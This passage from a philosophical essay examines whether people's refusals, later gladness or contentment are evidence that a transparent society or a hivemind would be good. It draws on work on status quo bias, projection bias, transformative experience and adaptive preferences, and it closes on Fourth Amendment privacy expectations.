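Rowland also pointed out that Boris's life is far more enjoyable in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think that this much pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. But he also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself.

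Rowland's result shows that people value reality, but not how much they value it, because even a slight preference would decide the choice when happiness is equal. Weijers's result suggests that many people would give up reality for enough enjoyment. People might treat privacy the same way. If so, one survey could find that nearly everyone favours privacy when other things are equal, and another could find that most people would trade it for a much better life, without anyone contradicting themselves.

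People's answers also depend on what others have chosen. In his 2018 experiments, Weijers offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that their families and friends had already gone into machines of their own and that there would be no further contact. In that group, 68 per cent thought they should accept. Staying out had become lonelier, though the machine was no better. A hivemind could gain members in the same way, as each person who joined made separate life less attractive for those who remained. A rise in acceptance would then be a reaction to changed circumstances, not evidence that people had come to think more highly of merging.

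### Testing for status quo bias

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general way to look for status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad, they are asked whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount cannot be improved on in either direction. If they can't, there is reason to suspect this bias.

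Suppose a man thinks it would be bad if everyone had less privacy than they have now. If he also thinks more would be better, as people who resent tracking by companies often do, he is not attached to the present level and passes the test. If he thinks more would be bad too, he is claiming that the present level is about right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because that level results from phone design, housing costs, court rulings and much else, and nobody chose it as the ideal.

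Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test adds a scenario in which something pushes the quantity away from its present level. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy could raise it by the same amount. Most people would use the therapy. Later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. If we would not then lower their intelligence to its old level, we have some reason to think that raising it would have been good even without the chemical.

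Applied to privacy, the test could go like this:

1. The man thinks that both more and less privacy than people have today would be bad.
2. A fault makes cameras and databases unreliable, so people become harder to observe. To keep society as open as it was, everyone could start publishing their bank records. He agrees that they should.
3. Years later, the fault disappears. With working cameras and published bank records, people now have less privacy than they had at the start. He has to say whether they should stop publishing.
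4. If he says they should carry on, he accepts a level of privacy that he rejected at the start, which suggests that status quo bias influenced his first answer. If he says they should stop, the test gives no support to reducing privacy, although he might just be attached to the level he remembers.

The same test can favour more privacy. Suppose a new kind of sensor can see through walls, and people shield their homes with a material that also blocks other kinds of snooping. If the sensors later stopped working, few people would probably want to remove the shielding, even if removal were free. The result therefore depends on how people answer the last question, and the test doesn't automatically favour the transparent society.

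These tests can also mislead. The man may have a good explanation of why the present level suits people. Privacy protects friendships and experiments in living, while openness exposes corruption, so the best amount may be somewhere in between. That is enough for the test, which requires only a reason to think that no change would be an improvement, though it doesn't show that today's amount is exactly right. He might add that laws and manners have grown up around the present level. That is a weaker reason, because they could adapt to another level in time, but it counts against a sudden change.

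Sometimes the losses from moving to a better arrangement outweigh the benefits. If a more open society would be better by 1 unit a year and the transition would cause a loss of 15 units, the benefits would take fifteen years to make up for the loss. A person who expects to live another ten years could reasonably refuse the change for her own sake while agreeing that the new society would be better. The double reversal test has a related weakness when applied to privacy, because people can't take back information that others have already read. At step 3, the man might tell people to keep publishing only because most of the damage is done. His answer would then be no evidence about whether they should have started.

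The tests also need a single quantity that can go up or down, and even privacy is not quite that. Someone may want politicians' finances to be more public and everyone's bedrooms to be more private. Individuality fits even worse. A woman might want to think more independently of her neighbours and also share more of her husband's feelings, which would mean less rational unity with the neighbours and more phenomenological unity with him. And people who share no experiences cannot share fewer, so on that dimension there is no opposite change to ask about. Perhaps the opposite of joining two minds would be splitting one mind into two. Most people would refuse that as well, but they could explain why one mind per body is about right, since two minds in one body would have to fight over what it does. That is a reason not to split minds, but it doesn't show that joining them would be bad.

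### How well do people foresee their own changes?

Even someone free of status quo bias might refuse to give up privacy or individuality because she wrongly expects to stay the same. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in their personalities, values and tastes than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

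People might exaggerate how much they have changed, so the researchers checked the personality results against a study that had followed the same people for about a decade. Reported and actual change were similar. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection soon after publication. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Her best single forecast is that she will stay where she is, even though she is sure she will change. If researchers compare that forecast with the size of past changes, they will conclude that she underestimates change even though she has made no mistake, so the illusion may be smaller than it looks.

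George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe a related error. People understand that their tastes will change and in which direction, but underestimate by how much. In the simplest version of their model,

predicted value = (1 − α) × value by future tastes + α × value by present tastes,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the bias. Suppose a man would value life in a transparent society at −6 by his present tastes and at +4 by the tastes he would develop there. If α is 0.5, he predicts a value of half of 4 plus half of −6, which is −1, and refuses something he would come to like.

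There is good evidence of this error for simple appetites. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later. When the snack was due at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry, 78 per cent of workers who were hungry as they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56 per cent of those who had recently eaten. Their current hunger influenced a choice that should have depended only on their hunger a week later.

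We don't think hunger changes a person's values, so we can easily call the office workers' choices mistaken. The man's refusal is harder to call mistaken, because living in the transparent society might change his values. If it would, he might understand this perfectly and still refuse, like someone who turns down Parfit's drug because she knows how much she would want it afterwards. The formula treats his future tastes as the correct standard, but projection bias is an error about what he will want, so it has no bearing on whether he should want it.

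People also make mistakes in predicting their feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked university staff how happy they would be in the first few years after a decision about tenure, a permanent academic post. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they did not, a gap of 2.5 points. People who had already been through the decision rated their happiness at about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they had not, a gap of 0.5. Gilbert and colleagues argued that the predictions were wrong partly because people don't foresee how well they will make sense of bad news and recover from it.

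Later researchers have disputed the size of such errors. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine and colleagues argued that researchers had often asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, but later asked them how they felt in general. Someone can be sad about losing a job while enjoying life overall. When they made the two questions match, predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimated their reactions in studies without this flaw. People probably do often exaggerate how bad a loss will feel, but by less than the early studies suggested.

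If this carries over to privacy, people who expect to be constantly miserable under observation are probably too pessimistic. But someone who loses a job keeps the same mind and much the same ability to cope, while deep merging might change both. Merging may also be a transformative experience, which means nobody can know what it is like before going through it. Studies of ordinary disappointments therefore give little guidance about how joining a hivemind would feel, and they don't show that people would adapt to it happily.

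### What a refusal is evidence of

A refusal is stronger evidence that a society is bad if people would have accepted it had it been good. Suppose that 80 per cent of people would refuse a transparent society if it were bad for them, and 70 per cent would refuse it even if it were good, because it sounds alien either way. If someone starts out undecided and hears one person refuse, they should raise their probability that the society is bad from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If better questions reduced the 70 per cent to 30 without changing the 80, the same refusal would raise it to about 73 per cent. Asking more people would not replace asking better questions, because they can all make the same mistake.

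The experiments suggest that researchers should tell respondents what they would gain, what they would lose, and whether their friends and family were joining. Researchers should also ask both whether respondents would join and whether they would leave if they already lived that way, then check whether respondents had accepted the scenario's assumptions. A person who still refused would probably be reacting to the trade itself.

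If people today refused to give up privacy, their refusal would be much better evidence of what they value now than of how they would feel later, so their reasons matter. A woman who wants privacy only for protection might change her answer if she learned more about the society's institutions. But a man who wants part of his life to be unseen is the best authority on whether he wants that. He could be wrong about how unhappy he would be without it, but an accurate forecast of his happiness might not change his answer.

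## Does being glad afterwards show that the change was good?

Suppose the man who wants part of his life to be unseen moves to a transparent society, and ten years later he says he is glad he did. A defender of the society will say that his earlier refusal was a mistake. People commonly reason this way about their own lives, and they are often right. But a person can be glad of a choice that was bad when they made it, even if nobody has deceived them and they are thinking clearly.

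### "I'll be glad I did it"

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By being glad she means preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not feeling happy.

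This reasoning plainly fails if the later preference is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. A drug might make someone pleased with terrible choices, for example. Harman sets such cases aside and asks whether the reasoning works when the person will be reasonable and well informed. Three of her examples suggest that it often doesn't:

- A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a child. She knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited.
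- The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they don't, deafness will shape his character and friendships, and they will love the man he becomes and not wish he had turned out utterly different.
- Someone who likes challenging authority is thinking of joining the army reserves in peacetime. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those changes.

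Each person can predict that she will be glad, but Harman denies that this is a good reason to go ahead, and the girl should obviously wait.

Harman thinks the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably be 90 per cent sure of something, on evidence at least as good as today's, you should arguably be 90 per cent sure of it now. Beliefs are always meant to match the truth, which does not change overnight, so you can treat your later self as an expert.

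Preferences are different, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. Once the girl has a son, her love for him makes it reasonable to prefer a life that includes him. At fourteen she has no son to love, so she can only compare having a child now with waiting, and waiting is much better. Years later she can admit that she should have waited without wishing that she had.

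If she had waited, her son would never have existed, so waiting would not have been better for him. Stevie, by contrast, would exist either way. Harman thinks he would be better off hearing, and that his parents could later accept that and still reasonably prefer the son they have. On her view, a preference can be reasonable even if the alternative would have been better in every way the person should care about. Many deaf people reject the assumption that a deaf life is worse, but Harman's objection to the principle does not depend on it. Her objection requires only that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving Stevie deaf just because they would later be glad they had.

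### Reasons that joining creates

Suppose a woman joins a small hivemind with her husband and four friends. They share many feelings and make plans together, but each keeps their own point of view. Ten years later she is glad she joined and gives several reasons. She had been lonely since childhood and no longer is. Her medical research is going better than when she worked alone. She loves the group as it is now, and she can't identify with the solitary woman she would otherwise have become. If she left, the others would lose some of their shared memories. She has also come to value shared feeling for its own sake.

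Her loneliness and her research gave her reasons to join, because she already wanted company and cures, and joining turned out to provide both. Harman's evening with the paper is similar, because the same fact made working the better choice and made her glad of it the next day.

Joining the hivemind created the woman's love for the group and her inability to identify with her solitary self. Harman lists attachments of both kinds as defeaters, meaning facts that cancel the support gladness would normally give to a choice. She could have these attachments even if she would have been much better off staying separate. The harm she would do to the others by leaving is a serious reason to stay, but there would have been no shared memories to damage if she had never joined. A hivemind can therefore give its members more and more reasons to stay even if it was never worth joining.

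The value she places on shared feeling is harder to classify. She may have discovered something good that separate people cannot appreciate, or merging may have made her want shared feeling the way Parfit's drug makes its users want their next dose. She would be glad in either case, so her gladness does not show which explanation is right.

If the six had merged completely, only the collective could be glad. It would be like people who say that their parents nearly aborted them and that everyone should be glad they did not. Harman agrees that such people can reasonably be glad to exist, but denies that this shows what their parents should have preferred before they were born. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Kieran Setiya argues in *The Ethics of Existence* (2014) that people should often affirm an inadvisable decision to have a child once the child exists, because of the moral impact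 of the child's existence, not because of love. If the same holds for a collective, even outsiders with no attachment to it might have a reason to affirm the merger. But this reason would arise only once the collective existed, so it could not have counted in favour of creating it.

### Glad either way

Most people in a long-lived utopia would be born there, so other people would have chosen it for them. In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard asks when a parent can justify a decision by predicting that the child will be glad of it. She looks for the child to endorse the decision itself, not just its result. If a father gambles his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, she may be happy with the money and still think he was wrong to gamble it.

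One of Howard's examples is a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son's gratitude does not justify what the father did. One reason, according to Howard, is that the injury left him fewer options and he may have adjusted to those that remained.

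She also discusses a case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. The patient will later approve, but if the psychiatrist can say only that the treatment made her approve, he has explained her approval without justifying anything. Rawls concluded that later approval is irrelevant. Howard thinks this goes too far, because all values have causes, and the patient might be able to defend her new ones without appealing to the treatment. Similarly, a hivemind causing its members to value merging does not by itself discredit their approval.

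Howard proposes considering the attitudes people would have in all the relevant possible futures. Harman would be glad if she worked on her paper and sorry if she went to the film, and this contrast supports working. If the alternative were an evening with an old friend, she might be glad whichever she chose, so her gladness would not favour either option. Howard thinks Stevie's parents are in this position, because Stevie would probably be glad of their decision whether or not he got the implant. She concludes that the parents have to decide on other grounds, not that the options are equally good.

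The same thing could easily happen with a hivemind. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to join one and a lottery admits 500. Ten years later, 470 of the members are glad they joined, and 470 of the others are glad they stayed separate. The members talk about closeness and shared discoveries, and the others talk about their marriages and the pleasure of having their own thoughts. A researcher who interviewed only the members would find 94 per cent approval and might take that as proof that merging was better, but interviewing the others would give equal support for the opposite conclusion. People become attached to the lives they have, so both groups might be just as glad whether merging was better or worse than staying separate.

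The problem also affects public policy. Lawyers and officials sometimes ask whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024) argue in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* that this criterion gives no determinate answer for some decisions.

Harman argues that we can't break the tie by asking which group is more glad. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She will be mildly glad if she decides against having another child, but if she has one, she will love the child and find the thought of life without it unbearable. She should still decide against it, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, whether or not the choice was wise. Members of a hivemind might likewise be more passionate about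 their lives than separate people are, even if joining was the worse choice.

If 470 members were glad but only 100 of the others were, Howard would count this in favour of merging, provided that both the gladness and the regret were reasonable. Harman is less sure, and raises the possibility of reasonably regretting a choice that was in fact best, but she leaves open whether this ever happens.

People who stay out of a hivemind might also regret it only because their friends joined, just as more of Weijers's respondents accepted the experience machine once their friends had gone in. So we should also consider a future in which nobody merges. If almost everyone in that future would be glad to have a separate life, the regret is no reason to create the hivemind.

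Attachment makes people more likely to approve of the life they have, so their disapproval is often better evidence than their approval. A member who loves her group but still thinks she should not have joined has reached that judgement despite her attachment, as has a man who loves his separate life but thinks he should have merged.

Harman thinks that when there is no special reason to distrust people's gladness about a choice, it is normally some evidence that the choice was right. Howard thinks that even then gladness is no evidence on its own, and that it seems to be evidence only because people usually have a good idea of how they would have felt about the alternative. The disagreement matters little for a hivemind, because the members' attachment is an obvious reason to distrust their gladness, and on either view we need to know why they are glad.

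### Choosing what nobody can imagine

So far we have assumed that people can predict how they would feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) doubts, in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, that they can do this by imagining the outcome. She asks readers to suppose that Dracula has offered to make them a vampire. The vampires they meet all recommend it. A friend who has accepted says that he found drinking blood disgusting at first, and that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one.

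Paul says a transformative experience changes a person in two ways. It is *epistemically transformative* because it teaches them what a new kind of experience is like. Someone who has never seen colour, for example, cannot learn from a description what light blue looks like. It is also *personally transformative* because it changes something central to what they care about. The two changes are often connected, because finding out what something is like can change what a person cares about.

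This makes it hard to decide by weighting outcomes by their probability, as the woman who feared abuse did with the transparent society. She could put a value on a society with abuses and on one without. But a woman deciding whether to merge might know that the operation succeeds half the time and still be unable to put a value on success, because that value depends partly on what merging is like. She also has to decide whether to use her present standards or the ones she would have afterwards.

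Paul's argument applies equally to people who refuse to merge. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that neither becoming a parent nor remaining childless is a rational choice if it is based on what the person imagines having a child would be like. Similarly, refusing to merge because one imagines it as suffocating is no more rational than joining because one imagines bliss. But a woman who refuses because she has promised to look after her father, and could not do so as a member, does not need to imagine what merging would be like.

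The difficulty is greater for a hivemind than for a transparent society. In a 2015 paper, Harman said she had known a good deal about parenthood in advance because she had a sister seven years younger and had been close to a friend's baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Paul replied that parenthood may then not have been transformative for Harman. Someone who grew up in a crowded house where everyone knew everyone's business might similarly have some idea of what a transparent society is like, but hardly anyone has experienced anything close to a shared mind.

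Paul proposes that people choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than whether they expect to enjoy it. She calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. On this view, a person can rationally join or refuse, depending on whether they want to make that discovery.

This proposal may help an individual who has to decide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections. Someone who has a child just to find out what it is like seems to ignore the child's interests. The proposal also doesn't help a person who must choose between two transformative options. Agnes Callard adds that it provides no way to value one revelation more than another. Her objection is the most serious for a proposed utopia, because living in a cruel society would also be a revelation. Someone curious about a hivemind could have a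 reason to join it without having any reason to think it good.

### Relying on other people's testimony

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that a person can know how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like. She imagines a mysterious box that many people have opened. Each reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated. They are all glad they opened it, they don't seem deluded, and their lives look more fulfilling than before. Harman thinks it would be rational to open the box, but to leave it shut if everyone had instead reported a horrible experience and seemed less happy since.

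She applies this to Cecile, who can't imagine being a parent. Cecile can ask parents, and people who have lived long lives without children, what they have gained and lost.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that someone who relies on testimony is no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like. She also thinks that people choose authentically only if they value the experience for themselves, without borrowing the values of others. This may matter to Cecile, who will have to live the life she chooses, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a society is good for its members. A researcher who never intends to join a hivemind can still use its members' testimony as evidence, so Harman's reply succeeds for that purpose even if Paul is right about authenticity.

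A person also has to know whether other people's experience applies to them. Sarah Moss, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, imagines that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't assume that her chance of finding birth miraculous is 50 per cent. Similarly, if most members of a hivemind were lonely before they joined, a man who loves solitude can't assume that he would like it as much as they do. He may not know which of his traits affect whether he would like it.

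Harman is more concerned that attachment may bias the testimony. Parents love their children and are reasonably glad to have them, but some will mistakenly infer that their lives have gone better than they would have without children. If they tell Cecile so, they will unintentionally mislead her.

Harman's solution is to ask for reasons. If a mother's main reason is that otherwise she would not have had her son, or would not have been the person she is, Cecile should give her judgement little weight. But the mother may recognise that being glad does not show whether she chose well. She may compare what she gained with what she lost and with what her life would otherwise have offered, and conclude that her life is richer. In that case, the worry about attachment gives Cecile no reason to doubt her.

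That last claim seems too generous, because attachment can affect which gains and losses a person thinks of. A hivemind member might carefully compare her old life with her new one and leave out the long walks she used to enjoy alone, because she hardly remembers why she liked them. Her testimony is more reliable on points others can check. If she says she used to lie awake worrying and now sleeps well, her old diaries and medical records may confirm it.

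### When a later endorsement carries weight

Retrospective endorsement carries most weight when the person cites facts that they learned from the change and that would also have persuaded their earlier self. Suppose a woman rejects a transparent society because she fears that people will misuse its records. If she later lives in one and finds that its courts reliably prevent this, her endorsement corrects her earlier judgement by the standards she held when she made it.

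The man who wanted part of his life to be unseen might give any of three reasons for his change of mind:

- He might say that almost nobody watches him. He can check this, because in a transparent society the watchers' conduct is also on record. This would have meant something to his earlier self, though perhaps not enough if he had wanted a guarantee.
- He might say that he met his wife there. This is an excellent reason to be glad, but he could not have had it before they met, and he might have married happily elsewhere.
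- He might say that he no longer understands why anyone would want to be unseen. His earlier self could have foreseen this change and refused because of it.

The test is harder to apply to facts that people can learn only by experience. Nobody could have told the hivemind member what shared feeling is like, but we can still ask whether it met a need she already had. If she had always wanted to be less lonely and found that shared feeling made her less lonely, she learned something that mattered by her old standards. If it met no earlier need, she may have started to value it at the same moment she learned what it was like, and her gladness does not show whether the new value is an improvement.

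An endorsement can fail this test and still be correct. A boy who hates his piano lessons might not be moved by any fact about music, yet at thirty he may be right that playing is worthwhile. His endorsement then needs support beyond the fact that he now holds it. He can give some by explaining what he hears in a piece of music to people who never took lessons, and some of them may come to hear it too. A hivemind member who says only that people have to join to understand might be telling the truth, but she gives outsiders no way to tell whether she has discovered something good or merely come to want what she has.

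## When is contentment an adaptive preference?

Asking how someone came to want what she has is one way to tell whether she discovered that it is good or merely adjusted her wants to fit it. If she wants it only because she could have nothing else, her preference seems a poor guide to what is good for her. This is the usual worry about adaptive preferences, though philosophers explain it in different ways and some doubt that adaptation is the problem.

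### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) used the story to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

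The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and tasting them would correct him. Richard Holton, in his preface to Elster's book, describes a harder case, in which the fox simply stops wanting the grapes. This fox is not mistaken or frustrated, yet Elster thinks he would have been better off with the grapes. If people likewise came to prefer whatever society they lived in, every society would satisfy them, and their satisfaction would give no guidance about which to choose.

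Elster does not object to all adjustment. Stoics and Buddhists may deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, which he calls *character planning*. A man who moves to a transparent society might similarly decide that minding the cameras is a waste of his life, and practise leaving his curtains open a little longer each week. The fox makes no such decision, because his preferences change without his awareness. Elster suggests that adaptation tends to make people think less of what is out of reach, while character planning tends to make them think more of what they can have. So a man who has come to enjoy chatting with passers-by through his open window sounds like a planner, while one who has decided that only criminals want curtains sounds more like the fox.

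Deliberate changes in desire can be troubling too. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about people who consciously get rid of their desires because their options have shrunk dramatically. A prisoner in solitary confinement might set out to stop wanting company, and succeed. Even though she chose this change, her contentment would not show that solitary confinement is good for her.

### One citizen and four criteria

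Suppose Ana has spent all forty years of her life in a transparent society, where anyone can look into any room. She is healthy, she has close friends and work she enjoys, and nobody has ever misused her records. When a visitor describes a room with a lock and no camera, she says she wouldn't want one. Whether her contentment is adaptive in a way that should worry us depends on the criterion we use for adaptive preferences.

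In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Ben Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster does not adequately explain why it does. Colburn's explanation is that adaptive preferences result from *covert influence*. An influence is covert if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference, so it could not keep working in the same way once she knew about it. She has not decided for herself on a preference formed this way. An advertisement can also influence someone covertly, by making them want a product through an association they would find ridiculous if they noticed it.

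Whether Ana's preference is adaptive by this criterion depends on facts about her that we don't yet have. If she dislikes the idea of a private room only because she has unconsciously registered that she can't have one, the influence is covert, since she could hardly accept that as her reason. But she may like open rooms because she grew up with them, as people like the food they grew up with. She can know this and still like them, so upbringing alone does not make her preference adaptive in Colburn's sense.

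This criterion could give surprising results in a hivemind. Two people who share their thoughts may each notice how the other's wishes shape their own, which would make the influence less covert than in an ordinary marriage. Colburn also allows that a person might openly decide to let an expert change his preferences covertly. A man who wanted to join the hivemind but dreaded losing his solitude could ask engineers to remove the dread by a method he would never notice. He would have planned his character, but his later contentment would be better evidence of the engineers' skill than of the hivemind's merits.

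Martha Nussbaum's criterion concerns what people want much more than how they came to want it. She lists ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as having good health and friendships. She describes malnourished women in a dry region of India who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that things could be different. Although they had not complained before, the lack of water was still unacceptable, because health is on the list however people feel about it. Nussbaum cares about whether people have the option, so she would distinguish someone who fasts by choice from someone who has no food, and a person who never locks her door from Ana, who has no lock.

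Under Serene Khader's criterion, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader thinks people generally want to flourish, so she expects such preferences to change when conditions improve. She also worries that outsiders will stop listening to the people they want to help if they decide those people lack autonomy.

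In *Adaptive preferences* (2015), Rosa Terlazzo distinguishes theories meant to explain well-being from political theories meant to help reduce oppression, and argues that each can correct the other. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), she requires in a later article that an adaptive preference both undermine the person's autonomy and arise from bad circumstances. Ana's preference would have to meet both conditions to count as adaptive on this account.

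The verdicts therefore depend on whether covert influence produced her preference and whether privacy is part of basic flourishing. The table is based on the assumption that her circumstances are bad only if privacy is part of basic flourishing.

| Ana's situation | Colburn | Nussbaum | Khader | Terlazzo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence; privacy is basic | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive, if she would probably change her mind | Adaptive |
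| Covert influence; privacy is not basic | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |
| No covert influence; privacy is basic | Not adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive, if she would probably change her mind | Not adaptive |
| No covert influence; privacy is not basic | Not adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |

The disagreements are partly about what the label "adaptive preference" is for. Colburn uses it to ask whether Ana's preference is her own, while Nussbaum and Khader use it to ask whether she lacks something she needs, because they want governments and aid workers to provide it. A preference can be entirely Ana's own and still be for a life that lacks something important.

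### Who decides what flourishing includes?

For Nussbaum and Khader, whether Ana's contentment is an adaptive preference depends on whether privacy is part of flourishing. But we wanted to use her contentment as evidence about whether people can live well without privacy. If we discount it because privacy is part of living well, or accept it because privacy is not, we have answered that question before hearing from her, and her contentment adds no evidence.

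Nussbaum's list mentions freedom from unwarranted search, but a defender of the transparent society will say that searches there are warranted because they are mutual and keep everyone safe. The list alone cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how much privacy people need.

An investigator can avoid some of this circularity by looking at goods that both sides already accept, such as sleep, friendship and the ability to think for oneself. If people like Ana slept badly, had shallow friendships or never disagreed with their neighbours, and these problems cleared up when they spent time unobserved, the lack of privacy would be harming them by standards they share with their critics. But this method can detect only the harm that losing privacy does to these other goods. If being unseen is also good in itself, as the man who wants part of his life unseen believes, people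 without it could do well on every other measure and still lack something.

Khader's third condition offers another way to address the problem, because it includes a prediction. If Ana and others like her tried private rooms and then gave them up, Khader would have some reason to doubt that their preference was adaptive. If they kept the rooms, that would fit her account, though they might have adapted to the rooms.

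Colburn avoids the circularity because he can ask about covert influence without deciding whether privacy is good. But his criterion also applies to people who love privacy. Most of them have always lived with doors and curtains. If some of them find transparent societies creepy only because they could never have joined one, their preference is covertly produced, as Ana's might be.

### Is adaptation really the problem?

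Donald Bruckner defends many adapted preferences as fully reasonable. Suppose a girl who hoped to be a concert violinist learns that she isn't good enough and comes to prefer teaching. Few people would tell her to distrust her love of teaching because she adjusted it to her prospects. Bruckner thinks we should presume that such preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them separates the good ones from the bad. If the teacher reflects on her preference and endorses it, she has good reason to act on it.

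He concedes that it is hard to say what kind of reflection counts. People can endorse irrational things even after reflection, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Ana, for example, may reflect carefully and endorse her preference, but she has never been unobserved, and she learned her standards for judging her society in that same society. Her endorsement would be a good reason to let her live as she likes, but a weaker reason for anyone else to adopt her society.

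Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), arguing that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. Comparing Ana with someone who hasn't adapted makes his argument plausible. Suppose Bea moved to Ana's society from a country where people have private rooms, and she never liked having one. If life without privacy stunts a person's thinking, it is as bad for Bea as for Ana, even though Bea hasn't adapted to anything. And if Ana's preference is problematic because it was covertly influenced, adaptation still isn't the problem, since advertising can covertly influence people without any adaptation.

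*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptation involves a distinctive error of reasoning. In one example, a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If she can't buy the efficient car, she may sensibly buy the elegant one. But if she then decides that fuel efficiency matters less, she makes an error, because her commute hasn't changed. In the main version of the error, people change what their reasons mean instead of how much weight they give them. For example, a widower who valued grieving alone might lose his privacy and then decide that real grief is shared with others.

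This explains what is wrong with the widower's preference, but it is hard to apply to Ana. She has never had a private room, so she had no earlier view for her circumstances to distort. We can only check whether her reasons are consistent. If she says closed doors make people suspicious, but sees nothing suspicious about a secret ballot, she may be using "suspicious" to mean whatever her society does not allow.

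Dorsey seems to be right that adaptation does not make a life bad, but adaptation can still make a preference weak evidence that the life is good. If nearly everyone who grows up in a transparent society would prefer it whether or not it was good for them, we learn little from Ana's preference about whether it is good for her, even if there is nothing wrong with her or her preference.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, argues that contentment can be wrongly labelled an adaptive preference. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they don't wish to be otherwise. Others often reply that these preferences are adaptive, and treat the testimony as a symptom of misfortune. Barnes accepts that people can adapt to deprivation, but she argues that this reply works only for someone who already assumes that being disabled is bad for a person, which the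 testimony disputes. A Victorian who assumed that women needed to marry to live well could have used the same reply to dismiss a contented woman who had never married.

Barnes's objection also has force in Ana's case, and against the claim that conjoined twins prefer to stay joined only because they know nothing else. Hating the thought of living an unusual life is not enough reason to call someone else's contentment with it adaptive. That judgment requires evidence about the person, such as signs that she ignores what she is missing, and those making it should look for the same signs in people whose lives resemble their own. If the evidence shows only that her preference would have been the same in any society, her preference deserves little weight, but it doesn't follow that her life is bad.

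### When surveillance lowers expectations

American judges face a similar problem. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had carried out a search when they recorded a man's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth. Under a test that Justice Harlan proposed and courts still use, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable.

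If "reasonable" means what most people expect, the government can weaken the right by violating it. Once officials have watched everyone for long enough, nobody expects privacy, and the watching no longer counts as a search. Courts can also weaken the right. When judges permit a kind of surveillance, people learn to expect it, and their lower expectations then seem to justify the ruling.

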